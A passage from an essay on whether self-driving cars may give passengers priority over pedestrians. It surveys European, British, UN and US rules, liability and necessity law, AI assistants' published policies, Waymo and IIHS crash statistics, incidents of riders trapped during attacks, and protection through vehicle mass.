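Ciuffo, Donà and colleagues wrote voluntary guidance on how manufacturers might show that they comply with the 2022 regulation. They offer no guidance on emergency operation, the part of the regulation that contains the two crash clauses. The regulation's application form has entries for specifications in emergency operation and a description of the safety concept, but no separate entry for how the software weighs passengers against other people.

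The required crash records wouldn't show whether a car gave its passenger extra weight either. A vehicle has to record events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre or a collision, with the time, position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. It doesn't have to record the harm the planner predicted for each path it evaluated. Investigators could establish that the car had hit the pedestrian, but they would need other evidence to tell whether it had favoured the passenger or misjudged the distance to the barrier.

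The general safety test also doesn't distinguish between risk to occupants and risk to other road users. The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparing the overall danger to both groups with that of a human-driven vehicle in a similar service. According to Ciuffo and colleagues, it suggests one possible benchmark of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Two fleets that each drove for 100 million hours and caused ten deaths would both meet this benchmark exactly, even if five of the dead were passengers in one fleet and only one was a passenger in the other.

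Manufacturers must notify authorities of crashes that cause serious injuries, and the guidance suggests they report how many occupants and other road users were killed or badly hurt. If they reported the figures for occupants and other road users separately, an authority could notice a fleet like the second one. It would still need simulator tests that vary the risks to find out whether the weight given to passengers was responsible.

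### Britain's draft principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves this question to a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must take into account when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of the statement, with ten principles. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. A ministerial letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the full regulatory framework.

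The Act sets two aims for authorised vehicles: they must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and they must make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Neither aim settles the standard case, since a careful and competent mother might still drive on because her daughter was beside her. The people the department consulted mostly described such drivers by their behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and interacting well with others, which helps in avoiding the dilemma but offers little guidance on resolving it.

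The sixth draft principle is more relevant. Under it, cars should keep risk low for occupants and everyone else on the road, without a "disproportionate increase in risk" for any one group. If a danger arises, the car should try to limit the harm it could cause. In the standard case, this favours hitting the barrier. The principle doesn't specify what to do when protecting the occupants endangers somebody else, and none of the ten principles deals with family or personal characteristics in a crash.

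The principle's limit on passenger priority depends on the baseline used to measure an increase in risk. In Bonnefon and colleagues' example of two companies, pedestrians are much safer with either company's cars than on today's roads, so neither company's cars increase the risk to them. Compared with the evenly balanced cars, however, the passenger-favouring ones kill 18 pedestrians instead of 10. The department's commentary is stricter than the draft principle because it says overall improvements should not come at the expense of any group's safety, with no allowance for a proportionate increase. But it doesn't specify a baseline either.

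Under the seventh principle, cars should be considerate around people at greater risk, including children, older adults and disabled people. This is compatible with the German and European bans on weighting people by personal features if the car slows down for a child near a school but doesn't give her life more weight once a crash is unavoidable. The department considered including passenger wellbeing among the principles but left it to other parts of the regulatory system.

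It also decided against a numerical safety target, partly because early British fleets will be too small to produce reliable statistics. The transport secretary will still have to publish a yearly assessment of how authorised vehicles perform. The sixth principle would be much easier to enforce if that assessment gave separate counts of injuries to occupants and to other people.

### The United Nations and the United States

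In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulation is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the relevant treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

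The British consultation quotes the draft regulation's general standard, which is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Like the similar wording in the British Act, this does not settle whether a vehicle may favour its passengers. A companion proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor vehicles after sale. The effect of such requirements will depend largely on how authorities interpret them. A guidance document was still in draft when a working group prepared to discuss it in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That document would be a natural place to explain how a manufacturer should treat people inside and outside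 the car.

The United States has no federal performance standards for automated driving, but NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, plans to write some (*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). It announced the plan on 30 July 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). The agency will fund a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data and speed up the work. It is also updating its guidance to developers for the first time since 2017, focusing on emergency responders, safety management, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash.

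The announcement does not address whether a car may favour its passengers. It lets Zoox, a robotaxi company, deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, so 5,000 could enter service before the consortium finishes. In the standard case and all its variants, nothing in the package would stop a manufacturer from prioritising passengers or family, though a court might later hold the manufacturer liable.

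An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA argues that the standards should cover more than ordinary driving, and that manufacturers should identify situations in which normal rules conflict with the safety of people outside the vehicle and demonstrate what the car will do. It also proposes a plain-language "safety contract" with the public. The article doesn't discuss passenger weights, but both proposals could easily include them, and a company that had to publish its value of *w* would find it harder to set a high one.

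### Drivers, carriers and necessity

Where no special rule applies, ordinary accident law does. In common law countries, a driver owes reasonable care to anyone her driving might foreseeably injure, including passengers and pedestrians. Courts make allowances for a driver reacting to a sudden emergency she didn't cause. A company that chose its car's response years earlier has little claim to the same allowance.

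Some places hold businesses that carry people to a higher standard of care. California's Civil Code, for example, requires a carrier for reward to use the "utmost care and diligence" for its passengers' safety. This is the closest that ordinary law comes to a duty of loyalty to passengers, but it governs how carefully the carrier must work and doesn't reduce the reasonable care it owes to pedestrians. It would therefore be a poor defence of *w* = 2.

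The more demanding standard of care owed to passengers may still influence what a cautious company does. Suppose a robotaxi swerves into a barrier to avoid a pedestrian and injures its passenger. The passenger can sue under that standard. If the car drives on and hits the pedestrian instead, the pedestrian has to show a failure of reasonable care. Even if both claims are worth the same amount, the passenger's may be easier to win, which would give the company a financial reason to protect the passenger first.

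German law distinguishes the strict liability of a vehicle's keeper from the liability of a driver who is at fault, according to a research paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service. Under strict liability, an injured pedestrian can claim compensation without proving that anybody drove or programmed the car badly. This helps the pedestrian, but the keeper or the keeper's insurer must pay first, even though the manufacturer chose how much weight the car gives to its passengers' safety.

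Family ties count most in criminal law. Germany's Criminal Code excuses a person who commits an unlawful act to avert a present and otherwise unavoidable danger to life from herself, a relative or someone close to her. A mother who endangers a stranger to save her daughter might therefore escape punishment. A taxi driver who does the same for a customer he doesn't know can't use this excuse, because carrying a passenger doesn't create the required personal tie.

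The excuse doesn't apply if the person can be expected to accept the danger, for instance because she caused it. The mother's act also remains unlawful even when she is excused. English courts are generally stricter about killing. In 1884 they convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy to eat him, and rejected their plea of necessity. In either country, anyone who sets a family weight in advance has the same problem as the user of Contissa and colleagues' knob, because no danger is present yet. Existing law may excuse a parent's partiality in an emergency, but that doesn't amount to permission to build the same partiality into a product.

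### Assistants that serve a user

Developers of AI assistants publish rules for cases in which helping a user would harm someone else. These rules are company policies, so the developers can change them. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its own rules above instructions from businesses that build on OpenAI's models, which in turn rank above instructions from users. A user therefore can't override a rule that protects other people, such as the one against revealing private information about them.

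Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes the people Claude acts for from everyone else, whose interests Claude should still take into account. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. Under these rules, Claude could help a landlord ask for a higher rent, but it should not lie to the tenant about a broken boiler.

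This compromise resembles a limited priority for passengers, since it favours whoever holds the role of user, but it gives no automatic priority to the user's family. If a woman rents a flat from her mother and each negotiates through her own assistant, the daughter's assistant should be as loyal to her as it would be to any other tenant.

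## What cars in service show

According to Morris (2016) in Fortune, Christoph von Hugo argued that a Mercedes should save the person in the car because, if you know you can save at least one person, you should save that one. This is an argument about certainty, and an impartial engineer could accept it in some crashes. Suppose that hitting the barrier carried a 0.30 chance of killing the passenger and a 0.20 chance of killing the pedestrian, because the car might clip her on the way. The expected harm would be 0.50 for hitting the barrier and 0.45 for going straight on, so a car with *w* = 1 would go straight on. In the standard case the argument doesn't help, because either option makes one person's survival certain, and choosing the passenger requires the further premise that people in the car come first.

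Daimler, which then owned Mercedes, soon said that the press had misquoted von Hugo and that the company had never decided in favour of occupants, according to Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*. It also said that neither programmers nor machines may weigh the value of human lives, and that German law forbids deciding for one person and so against another.

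The claim of misquotation is hard to assess. Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* contains the same sentences and attributes them to Mercedes executives who had spoken to the magazine, but one outlet could have copied them from another. Car and Driver, which ran the original interview, told Jalopnik that it hadn't yet heard of any error.

Taken literally, the correction leaves a car with no lawful option in the standard case, because every manoeuvre favours somebody, even braking in lane. It also goes further than the 2021 German law, which forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. And a company can truthfully say it never decided to favour occupants while selling cars whose software gives occupants' safety a weight that nobody deliberately chose. Jalopnik also pointed out that a luxury brand sounds monstrous if it promises to save its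 customers and may lose them if it promises to save pedestrians. Companies therefore have strong reasons to avoid a plain answer, so neither the remark nor the correction is good evidence of what the software would do.

### Injuries inside and outside the car

The self-driving car company Waymo publishes far more about its crashes than about whose safety its cars prioritise. It compares the number of crashes its cars had over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, with the number it would expect from average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The table shows crashes in which anyone reported an injury.

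| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

These are large improvements for pedestrians and cyclists, who don't have a car's structure to protect them. But the figures don't separate Waymo's riders from people in other vehicles. Waymo counts the worst injury to anyone in a crash because, it says, focusing on its own occupants could hide harm to people outside the car. The federal reports it relies on also give only the highest injury severity in each crash, so when a Waymo and another car collide at a junction, the injured person could be in either.

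Airbag data come closest to separating the risk to a Waymo's own passengers from the risk to people in other vehicles. Waymos had 0.05 crashes per million miles that set off their own airbags, 95 per cent below the human benchmark of 1.06. They had 0.29 crashes per million miles that set off an airbag in any vehicle, 82 per cent below the benchmark of 1.61. Subtracting the first pair of figures from the second leaves the crashes in which only another vehicle's airbags went off. Waymos had about 0.24 of these per million miles, compared with about 0.55 for the benchmark, a much smaller reduction of about 56 per cent.

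Rear-end crashes could explain this, though a critic could take it as a sign that the cars protect their riders first. A driver who runs into the back of a Waymo is likely to set off his own front airbags but not the Waymo's, and the Waymo can do little to stop him. Such crashes account for 34 of the roughly 80 airbag crashes in Waymo's record.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has independently checked part of this record. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), examines the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. The companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers leave many small crashes unreported, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 736 crashes, 159 met or might have met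 that test, and 64 of those involved Waymos with no human driver.

Over about 50 million miles, the autonomous cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 60 to 75. Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent. Among the larger samples, the advantage was smallest in San Francisco, at 35 per cent, though Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may explain this.

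The study has much less data on who was hurt, with one Waymo crash involving a pedestrian, three involving cyclists and one involving a motorcyclist. For cyclists, the result is compatible with anything from 62 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers to more than three times as many. Waymo's own figure of 86 per cent fewer lies outside that range, but the two aren't directly comparable because Waymo counts only crashes with injuries and raises the human figure to allow for unreported ones. Teoh and colleagues also warn that the federal reports are more likely than police records to include very minor incidents with cyclists. The earlier, peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found statistically significant reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists over 56.7 million miles. The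 improvement for people outside the car is therefore probably real, though its exact size is less certain.

Empty cars complicate any comparison between people inside and outside the car. Teoh and colleagues found that nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes. A fleet that drives half its miles empty will injure fewer occupants even if its software gives them no priority.

Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so nobody can calculate crashes per mile for other companies, such as Zoox. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports, which doesn't require mileage. But a crash type's share can rise even as the risk of it falls. If a company cut pedestrian crashes from 10 to 5 and all others from 90 to 15, pedestrian crashes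 would rise from 10 to 25 per cent of the total even though their number had halved.

### Why the counts can't reveal a weight

Suppose that human drivers seriously injure 100 pedestrians and 100 of their own occupants over a certain distance. Two self-driving fleets cover the same distance and avoid every crash except 20 like the standard case, whose risks are now taken as risks of serious injury. The impartial fleet steers into the barrier each time and injures about 6 passengers and no pedestrians. The fleet with *w* = 2 drives on each time and injures about 9 pedestrians and no passengers. Both fleets could advertise that they had cut injuries in each group by more than 90 per cent.

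Waymo's 93 per cent reduction for pedestrians is compatible with both an impartial car and one that favours its passengers. A worse figure would not distinguish the two either, because even an impartial car might injure pedestrians by noticing them late.

Crashes into barriers might show whether a car would sacrifice its riders, but Waymo has had no single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment. Human drivers would have had about 54 over the same distance. The cars "have never run off the road into trees", as an interviewee told Claims Journal (2026). This is probably because they seldom lose control or face the choice, though it could also mean that they would not sacrifice their riders. They had only seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles, so hitting a barrier instead could rarely have helped. Even in those seven, the car may not have struck the pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues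 found that, across all companies, the self-driving vehicle was the striking vehicle in only 3 of 20 reportable collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and scooter riders.

Near misses would be far more informative, provided that the car stored the paths it considered and the risk it predicted for each person on each path. When one path is safer for the passenger and the other is safer for someone else, the difference in the other person's risk can be divided by the difference in the passenger's. The result is the lowest *w* that could explain choosing the passenger's safer path, or the highest that could explain choosing the other person's. The figures below are invented, in deaths per million such manoeuvres, with the passenger's risk first, and they assume that both paths take equally long.

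| Near miss | Path taken | Path rejected | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 7 | 3 and 4 | *w* is at least 1.5 |
| Second | 6 and 2 | 4 and 7 | *w* is at most 2.5 |
| Third | 2 and 8 | 5 and 2 | *w* is at least 2 |

Investigators could place this car's weight between 2 and 2.5 from three near misses in which nobody was hurt. Real logs would be harder to interpret, because planners also take delay and comfort into account, and a neural network may never calculate a separate risk for each person. If it doesn't, investigators would have to replay the scene in a simulator with the risks changed. If the system does predict each person's risk, investigators could also use those predictions to distinguish favouritism from perception errors that can look like it.

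American crash reports don't show whether a car gave its passengers priority. They cover crashes but not near misses, and nearly all the narratives that Teoh and colleagues read were partly or entirely blacked out. The researchers ask for standard mileage reports, one record per crash and consistent codes for damage and injury. Those changes would make crash rates much easier to monitor, but a regulator studying passenger priority would also have to ask for the predictions made by the car's planning software.

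### Riders who could not leave

The clearest evidence of how a robotaxi company ranks its riders against people outside the car comes from incidents without a crash. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco stopped in front of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other people. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that the car did not move because such cars stop when a person is close by. Waymo's support staff told the riders that the company would not direct the car away while someone was standing near it, and that the locked doors would keep them safe. After about six minutes, the man wandered far enough away for the car to leave.

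That May, Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat of a Waymo for about ten minutes while two vandals shattered the windscreen, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). He could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, and Waymo later refused to give him its video of the attack.

SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether the car should have tried to get away even if it might have struck the attacker or a pedestrian. The attacker is responsible for the danger in a much stronger sense than McMahan's careful driver is, so he has little ground for complaint if the car creeps forward and bruises him. A pedestrian who did nothing to create the danger has a much stronger claim not to be hit, as did the onlookers who gathered round Fulop's car.

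Suppose the attacker has a 0.02 chance of breaking in and seriously injuring each of three riders, and creeping forward has a 0.03 chance of seriously injuring him. The riders' expected harm is 0.06, twice his, so an impartial car would move even if it ignored who was to blame. The policy that Waymo's staff described would keep the car still, because it depends on whether somebody is near and not on how much danger the riders are in. This puts the riders' security second, but it doesn't show that the planner uses a passenger weight *w* below 1 in traffic. A planner that predicts only collisions doesn't estimate the risk of assault, so *w* can't affect how it treats that risk.

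The policy of keeping the car still is defensible. Software that can't reliably judge a pedestrian's age is unlikely to distinguish an attacker from a confused man who needs help, and a mistake could crush someone. Some riders also prefer the policy. After five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles, Anders Sorman-Nilsson told Griffith that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. But anyone who knows that the car won't move can trap its riders, just as the kidnappers Francis and Karhu describe would respond to a known program. Waymo says such attacks are rare, and a handful of riders' accounts isn't enough to show otherwise.

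A carrier could help its riders without endangering anyone by letting them sound the horn, having staff speak to the attacker through a loudspeaker, calling the police at once and handing over the video afterwards. Loyalty to passengers requires at least this much, so Watson's complaints about the horn and the footage are stronger than a demand that the car drive at people.

A stopped car can also harm people outside it. Streetsblog USA notes that crash statistics leave out cases where cars block emergency responders, and that federal regulators warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles doing this. The figures above don't include a patient whose ambulance arrives late because of a stopped robotaxi, or a rider whom somebody terrorised for ten minutes.

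### Protection by weight

Ordinary cars have favoured their occupants for decades without any software. If two 1,200 kg cars collide head-on at 15 metres per second each and stay locked together, each car's velocity changes by 15 metres per second. If one driver has bought a 2,400 kg SUV instead, her velocity changes by 10 metres per second, a third less, and the other driver's changes by 20, a third more. Waymo's researchers describe this change in velocity as one of the best predictors of injury when vehicles collide.

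If the other driver also buys a 2,400 kg SUV, both figures return to 15. Each has paid for a bigger car and neither is safer in this crash than when they both drove small ones, which is the same trap as the one Ada and Ben fell into with their settings. (The arithmetic leaves out how well each car's body absorbs the impact, and how its owner drives.)

A car's weight matters less to a pedestrian. A 1,200 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second changes a 75 kg pedestrian's speed by about 9.4 metres per second, and a 2,400 kg car at the same speed changes it by about 9.7. The shape of the front probably matters more. A low bonnet strikes an adult's legs, while a tall, blunt one strikes an adult's chest or a small child's head.

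Buying a heavy car is a form of passenger priority because it protects whoever is inside. It does not protect the owner's daughter when she cycles to school, and neighbours' heavy cars put her in more danger. The extra mass affects every collision with a lighter vehicle, whereas programming the planner to favour passengers matters only when the car has a choice of paths.

The law allows manufacturers to sell large cars that protect their occupants but endanger other drivers, and a manufacturer might ask why it may not sell software that does the same. Berkey answered that SUVs should trouble us more than they do. Sales figures can't show that he is wrong, because many people buy large cars for the space without thinking about other drivers, and those drivers have no part in the purchase.
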